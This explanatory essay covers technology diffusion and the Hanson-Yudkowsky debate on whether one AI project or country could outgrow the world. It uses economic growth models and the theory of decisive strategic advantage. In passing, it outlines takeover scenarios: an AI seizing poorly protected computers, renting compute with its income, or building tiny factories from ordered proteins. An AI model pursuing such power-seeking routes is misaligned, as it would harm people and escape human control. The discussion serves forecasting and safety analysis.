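# How fast a local technological advance spreads through the world economy

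## What it means for an advance to be local, and how it spreads

Large technological advances usually begin in one place. A firm or a country finds a better way of doing something and profits from it for a while, and then others buy the result, copy it or invest in it. Economists call the spread of a technology's use, or of the know-how to make it, diffusion. It affects the incomes of poor countries, which rely mostly on technology from abroad. It also matters in a newer dispute, begun in 2008 by the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, over whether a single AI project could outgrow the rest of the world before anyone caught up.

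An advance is local when the firm, project or country that first has it is small relative to the world economy. Suppose every shoemaker in the world spends $20 to make a pair of shoes and sells it for about $20. One firm then invents a machine that cuts its cost to $10. If it charges $18, it undercuts every competitor and keeps $8 of the $10 saving, while the buyer gets $2. The innovator's share of the total benefit, here 80 percent, is called value capture. Once a second firm has the machine, competition pushes the price down towards $10, and nearly all of the benefit goes to buyers.

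### Buying, copying and investing

Trade brings the change to customers abroad. A country that imports the $18 shoes is better off by $2 a pair from the first shipment, but it learns nothing about the machine. For this reason Keller (2004), in *International Technology Diffusion*, a survey of the economic research, calls the import of goods a "relatively weak form" of diffusion. If the firm exported the machine itself, foreign shoemakers would match its costs but still could not build or improve the machine. Keller's stronger form of diffusion begins when foreign technology makes a country's own researchers more productive, because that suggests they have mastered it.

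A story in *Idea gaps and object gaps in economic development* (Romer, 1993) separates the two effects. A writer has accidentally deleted the only copy of a 1,000-page manuscript and does not know that file-recovery software exists. A friend who owns the software could offer to recover the file for $10,000, and a desperate writer might accept and be better off. The friend could instead take a few seconds to give the writer a copy of the program. The writer gets the manuscript back either way, but needs the program to recover the next one alone. Romer says the writer has an idea gap, whereas someone without a computer has an object gap. Closing an object gap is expensive because somebody has to pay for the computer. The owner of an idea can give it away and still have it. Economists call such goods non-rival, and this is why copying can in principle spread an advance much faster than building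 things can.

A rival shoemaker first has to get hold of the idea. Levin, Klevorick and colleagues (1987) asked research executives in 130 lines of business to rate ways of learning about a competitor's technology, from 1 for useless to 7 for very effective. For new products, independent research scored highest, at 5.00, followed by reverse engineering (taking the product apart to see how it works) at 4.83 and licensing at 4.62. Hiring the innovator's research staff scored 4.08, and publications and technical meetings 4.07. These ratings are opinions about what works and give little information about how long it takes. A follower with no research skill of its own can hardly use the top-rated method.

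For new production processes, most of the scores are similar, but reverse engineering falls to 4.07. If the shoe firm sells its machine, rivals can buy one and dismantle it, but they can learn much less about the machine if the firm keeps it inside the factory and sells only shoes.

Rivals can also steal technology. In *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, Glitz and Meyersson (2020) studied the information that East German informants in the West sent home between 1970 and 1989. They estimate that without the spying, the ratio of East German to West German total factor productivity (the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital) would have been 13.3 percent lower at the end of the Cold War. A relatively small number of high-quality pieces of information produced most of the gain, and sectors closer to the West German frontier gained most. The gain was large, but it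 took a state intelligence service two decades and did not close the gap with West Germany.

Technology is hard to transfer even when its owner wants to share it. Keller reports an estimate by the economist David Teece that when companies moved technology between their own branches, the transfer accounted for almost 20 percent of total project costs on average, and 36 percent for machinery. Part of the know-how is tacit, meaning that skilled people cannot fully write it down and pass it on best by showing someone in person. Even with the blueprints, our shoe rival may need some time to learn to make good shoes.

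The third channel is investment. A foreigner who owns shares in the shoe firm collects part of the $8 without buying any shoes. Cross-border shareholdings are already very large. A U.S. Treasury survey found that foreigners held $19.9 trillion of American company shares at the end of June 2025, and a separate Treasury count put American holdings of foreign shares at about $15.3 trillion at the end of that year. A big advance by a listed American company would enrich many people abroad, but very unevenly, because only those with savings invested in the company would gain, and owning shares would not give them knowledge of the technology.

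The firm can also invest abroad by building a factory there. The host country then gets wages and workers who have run the machine and may one day leave for a local competitor. Romer thought that letting multinational firms profit from bringing in ideas was the quickest and most reliable way for the poorest countries to close their idea gaps. But several reviews of the research found no substantial spillovers from foreign-owned plants, meaning benefits from one party's research that reach others who did not pay for it. Keller considers that conclusion too pessimistic and points to newer studies that found large spillovers.

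A country can therefore share in the gains from an advance without being any closer to reproducing it. For living standards, sharing in the gains is most of what matters, and cheap shoes are as good as a machine for making them. But whether the innovator could come to dominate depends on who else can make the product, or something as good, because only they can hold its growth in check. Customers and shareholders benefit only as long as the innovator keeps selling to them and paying them, and if it stops, they have no means of competing with it.

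### Growth, takeoff and dominance

Output share is the simplest measure of dominance. If the world produces $100 trillion of goods and services in a year and one firm produces $1 trillion of that, the firm's output share is 1 percent.

An economy that grows exponentially expands by the same percentage every year, so its doubling time is constant. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay from a research group that studies the consequences of advanced AI, puts the doubling time of national economies in recent history at roughly 30 years, or about 2.3 percent growth a year. When two economies grow at the same rate, their relative size stays the same. The American economy is about eight times the size of the British one, and it still would be after a century of equal growth.

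Growth is superexponential when the growth rate rises as output rises, so that each doubling takes less time than the one before. Forethought expects this kind of growth once AI can do both mental and physical work, because an economy could then use its output to make more workers, who would produce more output. Forethought acknowledges that most economists do not expect AI to speed up growth by much.

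Takeoff speed is how fast AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far greater ability or economic effect. Some writers measure it in calendar time and others by how quickly the doubling time of world output falls. In a local takeoff, one project pulls far ahead of the rest of the world combined.

The kind of lead that people worry about most is a decisive strategic advantage, which Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) defines as a lead in technology and other resources large enough to allow "complete world domination". A party can have this advantage without ever using it. The advantage also depends on the period. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* entry notes that weapons that would have conquered the world of the year 1000 might not conquer today's. A large share of world output isn't required, since a small state might have a decisive strategic advantage if it had a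 weapon no one could counter. But a party that produced 99 percent of the world's output would probably have the advantage too, and could have reached that share without attacking anyone.

### How much a head start is worth

Lead time is how long a follower takes to reach the level the leader has now. To see what a given lead time means in terms of size, suppose that two economies follow the same exponential path with doubling time *D*, and that the follower is *L* years behind. If the leader starts from an output of *Y*, then after *t* years it produces *Y* × 2^(*t*/*D*). The follower produces what the leader produced *L* years earlier, *Y* × 2^((*t* − *L*)/*D*). Dividing the first by the second leaves

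leader's output ÷ follower's output = 2^(*L*/*D*)

The ratio doesn't depend on the date *t*, so it stays constant as long as *L* and *D* do. The exponent *L*/*D* is the number of times the leader doubles during its lead.

| Lead time (*L*) | Doubling time (*D*) | Doublings (*L*/*D*) | Leader's size relative to follower | Leader's share of their joint output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 30 years | 1/3 | 1.26 | 56% |
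| 6 months | 1 year | 1/2 | 1.41 | 59% |
| 6 months | 1 month | 6 | 64 | 98% |

At the growth rates of recent history, a ten-year head start makes the leader's economy about a quarter larger than the follower's. If economies double every year, a six-month head start makes it about 40% larger. If they double every month, the same six months makes it 64 times as large.

The rule assumes that leader and follower are the same size when they reach the same stage, which is rarely true of a local advance. When they differ, the ratio has to be multiplied by their relative size. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so the rest of the world, taken as one follower, is about three times as large. For the United States to draw level, 2^(*L*/*D*) has to equal 3, which takes about 1.6 doublings, or a lead of 48 years with a 30-year doubling time and around seven weeks with a monthly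 one. A single project is much smaller relative to the world, so it needs more doublings. In the discussion under Katja Grace (2014), *Superintelligence 7*, part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, one participant quoted an estimate that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need a roughly 10,000-fold gain in productivity to outcompete the world, which is more than 13 doublings. The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied that even this would give the team only a modest fraction of world output.

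The rule also assumes that both parties follow the same path. Followers who can copy often advance faster than the leader did, as Japan and China did in the 20th century, and this shrinks *L*. A follower that lacks some essential input may never start on that path. If growth is superexponential, there is no single *D*, and one has to count the doublings the leader completes during its lead.

### Whether leads shrink as growth speeds up

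The ratio in the table rises from 1.41 to 64 only because the lead stays at six months while the doubling time falls to a twelfth of its original length. If the lead also fell to a twelfth, or about two weeks, the ratio would stay at 1.41 however fast the world was growing. Whether a local advance can turn into dominance therefore depends heavily on whether lead times shrink as fast as doubling times.

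Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that one power could still gain a decisive advantage even if advanced AI arrived gradually. Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, started from Christiano's prediction that the arrival of advanced AI would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. Kokotajlo thought a power 30 years ahead of everyone else in the industrial era could have conquered the world, so a lead of between about four months and three years should be enough in the faster era. Technology projects quite often have leads of that length already. Kokotajlo also saw no reason for leaks and spying to speed up 10 or 100 times along with everything else, because humans would still be running the companies. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build its first bomb.

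In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021), Kokotajlo withdrew a central step of this argument. He had confused two measures of a lead: the number of ideas the leader has and the follower lacks, and the time the follower needs to catch up. If the leader is hoarding 100 ideas and the follower gains 100 a year, the follower is one year behind. If the general pace of discovery rises and the follower gains 1,000 a year, the same 100 ideas keep it only about five weeks behind.

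Kokotajlo compares two projects to identical cars accelerating on a highway ramp, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them grows, but they are still three seconds apart on the highway. Projects behave like this if each keeps all its discoveries to itself, and the 64 in the table rests on the same assumption of a fixed lead in time. If the leader instead produces only a tenth of its new ideas in-house and takes the rest from public research, most of the acceleration comes from research that helps both projects equally, like a wind pushing both cars, and the lead in time shrinks dramatically.

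Much therefore depends on how much of the world's progress the leader produces itself and manages to keep. Kokotajlo still thought that a company doing 30 percent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years could probably gain a decisive strategic advantage. One commenter added that leaks and spying are largely social activities and might stay slow while research sped up, which would make hoarding easier. Kokotajlo agreed that this would matter, but was unsure whether it would offset the automatic shrinking of leads.

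## Arguments about whether a small project could outgrow the world

Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed mainly about how much progress a small project can make by itself, and keep to itself. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013) collects the blog posts they exchanged in late 2008. ("Foom" is slang for an AI improving itself extremely fast.) Both thought machine intelligence would more likely than not arrive within a century, and both expected it to make growth much faster, but they disagreed about whether that growth would be local. Hanson put the chance that a single AI would change suddenly and without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful at less than 1 percent, and he thought Yudkowsky put it at more than 10 percent.

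### A company that improves its own tools

Hanson opened with an imaginary company called UberTool. People can sometimes use a set of tools to improve one another. For example, better computers help engineers design better chips, which go into better computers. When this loop is short and each improvement contributes a lot to the next, the tools can improve together very quickly. Hanson thought that these bursts usually ran out soon, and that at most three in human history had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy. UberTool has found a promising set of tools and plans to spend millions to produce such a burst. It may sell some minor patents but will keep its main improvements secret until its costs are low enough to enter and dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working.

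The closest real case to UberTool that Hanson knew of was that of Douglas Engelbart, an American computer pioneer who proposed in 1962 using computers to build tools that would help people make still better tools. Six years later his team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Its tools do not seem to have made it radically productive, even at improving those tools. Hanson doubted that seeing modern software would have helped the team much. Most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users. Hanson asked why anyone should worry about a small team with an AI if nobody needed to worry about UberTool.

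Yudkowsky agreed that Engelbart could not have outgrown the world, and put this down to weak feedback. What matters is how much further improvement each improvement leads to, a quantity he called *k*. One of his examples was an optimising compiler, a program that rewrites other programs to make them run faster. Suppose it makes itself 20 percent faster, and the faster version gets 20 percent more improving done in the same time. The next version is then 24 percent faster than the original and the one after that 24.8 percent, but the total never passes 25 percent. Each gain is a fifth of the one before, so *k* is 0.2. In general, a first gain of *g* adds up to

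*g* + *gk* + *gk*² + … = *g* ÷ (1 − *k*)

as long as *k* is below 1. If *k* is above 1, each gain is bigger than the last and the sum has no limit.

Engelbart's tools made typing and revising easier, but most of the work of writing is thinking of good sentences and arguments. If he overestimated tenfold how much of the effort went into typing and revising, a hoped-for gain of 20 percent would be only 2 percent. His team also got most of its technology from outside. When a group makes only 1 percent of the progress it uses, a 50 percent rise in its own productivity speeds up its overall progress by half a percent. Kokotajlo later made a similar point about companies that take most of their ideas from public research.

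Hanson thought Yudkowsky was underrating computers, which had surely made office workers far more productive than in 1950. Yudkowsky replied that only gains that go into making better tools count towards *k*. By then the two agreed that Engelbart's project had never had a chance of outgrowing the world. They still disagreed about whether an AI project could have a *k* above 1, and whether it could do most of its research without the rest of the world.

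### What makes a winner's lead larger or smaller

In a post called *Friendliness Factors*, Hanson listed 15 things that affect how far ahead the best firm will be when several compete to make the next version of a product. Some of them widen the gap. It is wider when competitors start with very different resources, when winning once brings resources that help a firm win again, and when something valuable is easy for the first firm to grab and defend. It also grows when competitors work for longer before anyone compares their results, when buyers are very sensitive to quality, and when laws stop firms from sharing designs or supplies. Hanson's last factor of this kind is lumpy design, which widens the gap because quality depends on a few crucial choices instead of many small ones.

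Other factors narrow the gap. Firms that need inputs from each other gain when their customers or suppliers do well. Leaks let competitors copy the leader, and shared standards help them understand and use what leaks. Authorities may step in to stop a few firms from winning too much, and several competitors can survive if there are many niches.

A few factors could make it either easier or harder for a small project to outgrow the world. With more competitors, the best firm tends to be further ahead of the average but less far ahead of the runner-up. Network effects may lead people to choose the product that others use, even if it isn't the best one. Firms that own large shares in each other may mind less if a rival wins, which Hanson thought would let them tolerate a bigger gap but also encourage them to share information.

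Yudkowsky agreed with every factor and added several. One was how differently the competitors are built, since a rival with a very different design can make less use of a leak. Another was recursivity, the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. He thought that recursivity and cumulative advantage explained why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart had not. Hanson didn't see why an AI should have more cumulative advantage than a human team with good tools. The two could agree on the whole list and still disagree about the outcome, because the list doesn't include weights for the factors.

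### What past transitions suggest

Hanson based his own estimate mainly on history. In *Economics Of The Singularity* (IEEE Spectrum, 2008), he divided the human past into three eras, each with a fairly steady growth rate.

| Era | Time for the economy to double | Speed-up over the era before |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting and gathering | about 250,000 years | |
| Farming | about 900 years | about 250-fold |
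| Industry | about 15 years | about 60-fold |

The first figure is based on population, which rose from about 10,000 to 4 million over 2 million years. Hanson wrote that if another transition followed the same pattern, the world economy would soon double every week to every month. Dividing 15 years by 250 and by 60 gives about three weeks to three months, so his forecast is faster than his figures imply. Either rate of growth would be far faster than any economists have observed.

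He expected the cause to be machines that could do most human mental work, most likely computer copies of human brains, known as emulations. The speed-up would happen even if these machines were no cleverer than people, as long as factories could make workers faster than parents can raise them and computers kept getting cheaper.

Hanson discussed how such gains are shared in his June 2008 essay *Outside View of Singularity*. An outside view is a forecast based on how similar cases turned out rather than on the details of the case at hand. He thought the first to adopt a new mode of growth had always gained an advantage, but a smaller one with each transition. The essay gives no figures for this. At one extreme, as he noted later in the debate, our form of life seems to have wiped out every trace of any other. Latecomers fared much better in the transitions to farming and industry. Britain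 started the Industrial Revolution but did not gain much relative to the rest of Western Europe.

He suggested three explanations. When groups can't share information, a new insight spreads mainly when those who have it displace everyone else. As sharing gets easier, the insight can spread without displacement. Groups that depend on each other also find it harder to displace one another, and the world has become interdependent on ever larger scales.

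The remaining explanation is that each successive economy doubled in fewer generations. If a generation takes 25 years, the hunter-gatherer economy took about 10,000 generations to double, the farming economy 36, and the industrial economy less than one. Hanson assumed that a first mover's advantage lasts for some fixed fraction of a doubling time, so a group with the advantage has fewer generations in which to multiply. From these explanations, he expected "only a moderate amount of inequality" in the next transition, and nothing like an AI in a basement taking over the world.

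The fixed fraction is a large assumption, because it requires lead times to shrink in step with doubling times. Software also reproduces much faster than people. If someone can copy an AI in an hour, about 700 generations fit into a doubling time of one month. Hanson acknowledged that this explanation was sensitive to generation times, but considered the trends towards sharing and interdependence fairly robust.

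A commenter on the essay pointed out another difference. Farming and industrial techniques are hard to hide, whereas a company can keep an AI's code on its own server and sell only the AI's services, like the shoe firm that keeps its machine inside the factory.

Three or four transitions are very few to draw a trend from. Hanson gave a chance of between a quarter and a half that the series of growth modes would not continue roughly as before. Yudkowsky objected to the series itself, arguing that past trends are a good guide while their causes stay the same, but that human thought was a main cause of every technological trend on record. He argued that nobody should expect computers to keep improving at the historical rate once researchers can think a million times faster. Faster researchers would presumably speed up progress, but this argument gives no reason to think that only one project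 would have them.

### An improver that improves itself

Yudkowsky began his case for an AI explosion by arguing that earlier progress had mostly left the process that produced it unchanged. Natural selection produced better animals, but apart from rare inventions such as sex, the animals did not change how natural selection worked. People have built up an enormous amount of science with the same kind of brain as the first farmers. An AI that understood its own design, however, could improve the intelligence it used to make improvements.

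Yudkowsky compared this to the difference between spending the interest on a bond and reinvesting it. If the owner spends it, total earnings *y* rise in a straight line, *y* = *mt*. If the owner buys more bonds, earnings grow in proportion to what is already there, d*y*/d*t* = *my*, which gives the exponential curve *y* = e^(*mt*). Technology already grows roughly exponentially while human brains stay the same. If technology also improved the researchers, Yudkowsky expected growth to become superexponential or peter out. Growth would stay smooth only if diminishing returns had exactly the right strength, which he thought unlikely.

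*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) sets out three possibilities. If *k* is below 1, each equal step of improvement takes an AI exponentially more work, and its progress fizzles out. If *k* is slightly above 1, AI gradually raises the growth rate of the whole economy, and no single system contributes more than a tiny fraction of the progress. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson, who had not confirmed it. If *k* is well above 1 and the improvements take effect quickly, one AI could race ahead.

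The speed of growth depends on how long each step takes as well as on *k*. In the first man-made nuclear chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942, each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones (*k* = 1.0006), and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. At the same *k*, it would have doubled every tenth of a second if a small share of the neutrons had not been released late. Similarly, an AI could grow faster by rewriting its software or renting more computers than if it had to wait for new chip factories.

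Yudkowsky pointed to human evolution as evidence that returns on intelligence are high. The step from *Homo erectus* to modern humans did not take ten times as long as the step before it, so natural selection doesn't seem to have run into sharply diminishing returns. Hanson answered that the fourfold difference in size between human and chimpanzee brains was far from enough to show this. The philosopher Thorstad (2022) also argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that the idea of runaway self-improvement depends on implausible assumptions about growth.

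Hanson tried to check Yudkowsky's account against history. He said that if the biggest speed-ups come from changes to the improver, then writing and science should have mattered most in the human era. But few early farmers could write, and what they wrote didn't help much with farming. Yudkowsky thought Hanson was reading too much into the theory. In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, he argued that farming was important because it led to trade, then to records of debts, and so to writing. He also said that his theory was about how fast people find new designs, which need not show up in population or output. This makes the theory hard to refute, and Hanson asked how anyone could be confident in it without connecting it to some kind of data.

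Even if *k* is high, growth need not be local. If a thousand companies shared every discovery, their collective *k* could be far above 1, and they would all grow explosively together. Yudkowsky therefore needed a further argument that the gains would stay in one place.

One of Yudkowsky's examples was the first replicator, the molecule or cycle of chemicals from which all life descends. Before it, nothing built on earlier successes. A star that burned longer did not pass on its design. The replicator copied itself with occasional errors, and some of the altered copies were better at copying themselves. Replicators became better at this without trading or sharing improvements with anything else, because, as he put it, "there were no partners from outside."

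The origin of life shows that something tiny can end up shaping a whole planet, but the first life had no living competitors. A new AI project would start among billions of people who already invent things and copy each other, and probably among other AI projects too. The comparison holds only if the AI is so much better at research that human efforts hardly count, which is what the argument is meant to establish.

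### Doing without the rest of the world

Hanson thought that futurists habitually underestimate how much people depend on each other. His 1999 essay *Dreams of Autarky* (autarky means self-sufficiency), which he brought into the debate, compared local takeoff to self-sufficient space colonies, something else people like to imagine but never seem to build. For one group to take over the world, he wrote, progress in its field would have to depend only on advances in that field, the group would have to be able to keep producing those advances, and progress in that field alone would have to be enough to take over everything else. Today, innovation in each part of the world depends on innovation in all the others.

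Yudkowsky accepted this for existing technology. He guessed that even the Soviet Union could not have taken over the world with a modern computer sent back to 1950, because our computer industry relies on a long chain of chip factories. A machine that could build anything from atoms, including copies of itself, would be different because it would contain its own supply chain. He admitted such a machine would probably not appear overnight. Factories might first make half of their own parts, then 90 percent, then 99 percent, while other countries followed close behind. He was willing to believe that no country would ever get a sudden advantage this way.

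Yudkowsky was more worried about what would follow. Suppose that several countries have such factories and are racing to run human minds on computers, and one succeeds first. If its digital researchers think 10,000 times faster than people, they do about a year's work in 50 minutes. A lead of one day would amount to 27 years of research, some of which could go into making the researchers faster still. One country could quickly pull ahead even if all had started at the same level. He conceded that they might stay at similar levels if they traded all their advances, or if each got most of its progress from the others.

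Hanson did not think full automation would make production local. For many bulk goods, a plant's output rises with its volume, but the cost of its machinery rises only with its surface area. Doubling output raises the machinery cost by only about 59 percent (a factor of 2^(2/3)), which favours a few large plants that supply everyone. Transport costs and the demand for variety favour many smaller plants instead. Hanson argued that automation could shift the balance in either direction, and that a project that depended on distant plants would find it harder to build what it needed unnoticed. Yudkowsky replied that an AI could order custom proteins by post and use them to build tiny factories. Hanson remarked that this assumed the AI was already extraordinarily intelligent.

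An AI might also grow without making anything. It could take over badly protected computers or, as Yudkowsky noted, find a profitable service and use the income to rent far more computers. A project that rents computers grows faster by trading with the rest of the world, but the computers' owners share in its income and could raise the price or cut off access.

Yudkowsky and Hanson also disagreed about how much opposition the world would provide. Yudkowsky thought that counting people overstated it. He argued that companies and universities routinely put obstacles in their scientists' way that reduce what they can do by more than 10 percent, and that a thousand scientists who talk to each other are not equivalent to one who has read and understood everything in the field, just as four chimpanzees are not equivalent to one human. If civilisation puts so little effective thought into most problems,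 an AI might overtake it on the few that matter without coming close to its total brainpower. Hanson later replied that the world may underfund research, but not vastly.

### Whether AI systems can use each other's improvements

Yudkowsky gave a technical reason to expect an AI's improvements to stay local. In 2008 every serious AI project had its own design, and he saw no sign of projects buying ready-made knowledge from each other. Even two copies of the same program that had separately learned about apples would store what they had learned in different forms. Changing its own code would be much easier for an AI than selling the change to an AI with different code. Hanson expected the designs to converge, because new technologies usually start out in many styles (some early cars ran on steam) before most producers settle on one.

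Hanson was right about this. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a review written about 15 years after the debate, notes that AI developers have largely settled on neural networks, and to a great extent on one design, the transformer. An improvement to the transformer can help with language, speech and images. Developers also routinely reuse parts of one trained network in another. They can sometimes merge two related image generators by averaging the numbers inside them, which would make no sense if the two stored their knowledge in unrelated ways.

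Standard designs remove a technical barrier to diffusion, but a company can still keep secret an improvement that would work well in its rivals' systems. If the improvement leaks, standard designs make it much more useful to whoever gets it.

Yudkowsky thought that ordinary people would lose out even if AIs shared everything with each other, because nobody can install an upgrade in a human brain. He wrote that humans in an economy of fast AIs would be like a country that cannot adopt new technology or receive investment. Trade might not help them either, because explaining a task to a slow and unreliable human could take an AI more effort than the work was worth. Hanson also expected most people to lose their wages if machines could do every job, but he thought that they could live on what they owned. IEEE Spectrum published his prediction that the wealth of people who owned land or machine-making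 businesses would grow about as fast as the economy. On that view, humans could share in the gains without being able to reproduce the technology, as long as the AIs or their owners kept respecting human property.

### How lumpy progress is

In his later writing, Hanson gave more weight to lumpiness, the degree to which progress comes in a few large advances, than to any other factor on his list. Suppose ten equally good teams are looking for the advances that lead to powerful AI, and each advance is equally likely to go to any team. If there are 1,000 small advances, each team will find about 100 and the luckiest perhaps 115. If there are only ten big ones, one team will usually find three or more, while several find none. The same total progress can therefore produce a close race or put one team far ahead, depending on the size of the advances.

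Hanson returned to this in *The Age of Em*, his book about brain emulations. Muehlhauser (2016) quotes the passage in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*. The passage compares local takeoff to the plot of a super-villain comic book. In this scenario, a small team finds a powerful new AI design, keeps it secret, and within days or months has an AI that is better at innovation or theft than the rest of the world combined. Hanson gives 15 reasons to doubt this.

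Several of his arguments are about AI itself. He argued that in 60 years of research, a system's overall design had made only a modest difference to its performance, new designs were becoming rarer, and better algorithms seemed to come from better hardware. He also argued that brains, like cities and economies, work well because they contain a large amount of useful detail.

He also argued from human evolution that human brains differ only modestly from those of other primates, and that people beat their rivals mainly by sharing culture. If so, the best-known takeover by intelligence depended on many minds learning from each other, and it gives little support to the idea that a lone genius could take over. He added that humans are poor at most mental tasks their ancestors didn't need, and that even very smart AIs would have biases.

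The rest are claims about economies: that most economic progress does not come from basic research, that most research progress does not come from a few geniuses, and that intelligence is not vastly more productive in research than in other work. These claims have more evidence behind them than most claims in the debate, but all of that evidence comes from a world in which humans do the research. Hanson's passage is also very compressed, and Muehlhauser agreed with a reader who complained that the works Hanson cites support his assertions less strongly than the wording suggests.

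Hanson has kept this position since. In a passage quoted in *Robin Hanson asks why not wait on AI risk*, he calls local takeoff unusually lumpy compared with the history of innovation, including innovation in computers and AI. He observed that recent AI systems were close to each other in ability and improving gradually. *Foom update* (Hanson, 2022) points out that people have usually waited for concrete examples of a technology before working out how to control it. Waiting is sensible if weak versions come well before dangerous ones, but very risky otherwise.

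In 2023 Hanson reduced the argument to three conditions. The advance would have to be very lumpy (arriving in a large jump), it would have to improve abilities broadly, and one project would have to keep it secret for a long time. He said each condition is quite rare. If each had a 1 in 10 chance and they were independent, the chance of all three would be 1 in 1,000. But a reader quoted in *What are reasonable AI fears* (2023) replied that an AI able to improve itself might well produce a jump that was both large and broad. If those two conditions always occurred together, the chance would rise to 1 in 100. These numbers are only illustrative, but the estimate depends heavily on whether self-improvement would cause several of the conditions at once.

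### How the side predictions have fared

Both men also made predictions that can be checked before superhuman AI exists. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* scores five of them. Yudkowsky was right that Cyc, a project to enter common sense by hand as millions of logical statements, would not lead to machine intelligence. Hanson had thought it promising. Yudkowsky also expected AI to arrive before brain emulations, which look as distant now as they did in 2008. Hanson did better at predicting how AI systems would share knowledge and whether improvements to one would help others.

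The fifth prediction was about computing power. Yudkowsky thought that good algorithms mattered far more, and that the right program running on a desktop computer from 2008, or even 1996, might match a human mind. Hanson put more weight on hardware and on many small contributions adding up. From 2012 to 2020, the computing power used in machine learning projects doubled about every six months, and much of the progress in the field depended on that growth. The review concludes that Hanson probably did a little better overall, though this depends on how much weight each topic gets.

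The need for computing power makes it less likely that a tiny project in a basement could outgrow the world, because the project would have to buy or steal an enormous number of chips and might attract attention. It is a weaker argument against a takeover by a large company. A company with billions of dollars' worth of chips has many suppliers and investors, but fewer rivals can afford to follow it.

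Yudkowsky looks better on a prediction outside the review's five topics. He doubted that anyone could build an AI with human-like skill at, say, biology research without giving it the general abilities to learn many other jobs. He guessed that Hanson instead expected a world of specialised AIs that could match a human only as a group. The leading AI models of 2026 are generalists that can each write software, discuss medicine and prove theorems.

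Those models arrived by a route that Yudkowsky had considered less likely. In 2008 he described an AI that uses huge amounts of hardware, cannot improve itself much, and rises fairly smoothly to average human ability because its programmers keep improving it. He said that such an AI would count somewhat against his view. But he ruled out that it could continue smoothly past the level of a very smart human without ever understanding its own workings well enough to set off an intelligence explosion. He expected the sharpest acceleration once an AI could do AI theory as well as human researchers. AI systems now do a growing share of the research at the companies that build them, so this prediction may soon be tested.

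## Growth models of a leading country or trading bloc

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued mostly without formal models, and mostly about a single project. In August 2025 Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, used a simple growth model to ask whether the country that leads in AI could outgrow everyone else until it produced more than 99 percent of world output. He did not consider whether other countries would use force to stop this, and he called his conclusions tentative. He began with countries that neither trade nor copy from each other, then added trade, dependence on foreign suppliers and copying one at a time.

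### When bigger economies grow faster

When growth is exponential, an economy's growth rate has nothing to do with its size. In Davidson's model the growth rate is proportional to output, so an economy that is twice as large grows twice as fast. If an economy produces *Y* and grows at the rate *kY*, where *k* is a constant (not the *k* in Yudkowsky's argument), its output rises by the growth rate times the output:

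d*Y*/d*t* = *kY*²

An economy that starts at *Y*₀ then produces, after *t* years,

*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ ÷ (1 − *kY*₀*t*)

An automated economy might grow like this because it could make more workers and, as it got bigger, do more research, which would make every worker more productive.

Suppose world output is 100, of which country A produces 60 and country B produces 40. If *k* is set so that A initially grows by 3 percent a year, B initially grows by 2 percent.

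| Years from the start | A's output | B's output | A's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 16.7 | 120 | 60 | 67% |
| 25 | 240 | 80 | 75% |
| 30 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 33 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |
| 33.3 | infinite | 120 | 100% |

When A's output becomes infinite, B's has only reached 120. Taking the reciprocal of each side of the formula gives 1/*Y* = 1/*Y*₀ − *kt*. In both countries 1/*Y* falls by *k* every year, so B's 1/*Y* always exceeds A's by 1/40 − 1/60, or 1/120. When A's output becomes infinite, its 1/*Y* is zero, so B's is 1/120.

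A holds 99 percent of world output when it produces 99 times as much as B. This happens shortly before the end, with A at about 11,760 and B at about 119, so A first has to grow 196-fold. If A starts with *a* and B with *b*, the growth that A needs is

98 × *b* ÷ (*a* − *b*)

A country that starts with 70 percent of world output needs to grow about 74-fold, and one that starts with 51 percent needs to grow about 2,400-fold.

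B reaches 60, where A started, after 16.7 years, and it reaches every later level 16.7 years after A did, so its lag in time never grows. A's share rises because the lead stays fixed while doubling times shrink, as in the 2^(*L*/*D*) rule. Davidson did a similar calculation for a leader whose economy is 50 percent larger than the follower's, which is a lead of about 14 years at today's growth rate of about 3 percent. If both economies later double every two years and the lead is still 14 years, the leader will be seven doublings ahead, or 128 times as large, with more than 99 percent of their joint output. A leader can therefore reach such a share if growth stays fast for much longer than the doubling time, even if it never comes near infinite speed.

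The result is sensitive to how strongly growth speeds up with size. If the growth rate rose only with the square root of output, A would have to grow about 1,600-fold to reach 99 percent of world output, and B would by then have grown 24-fold. B would be very rich by today's standards, even with 1 percent of world output.

### Limits on accelerating growth

No real economy will produce an infinite amount. The formula can hold only while growth keeps speeding up, and eventually the time it takes to build a factory, the supply of energy and materials, or the limits of technology would stop the acceleration. Davidson thinks that labour and machinery could eventually double in weeks. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) reviewed nine objections to very fast growth and found most of them unlikely to be decisive. It concluded that such growth was plausible if AI could replace most human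 labour, but that nobody should be highly confident of it, partly because regulation and physical bottlenecks might slow it.

Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, estimated how fast a fully automated economy could grow without any new technology beyond the AI and robots themselves. He used US government tables of what each industry buys from every other to calculate how fast such an economy could reproduce its own machines, including the robots and chips that replace workers. With 2017 production methods, he estimated that it could double its output about once a year.

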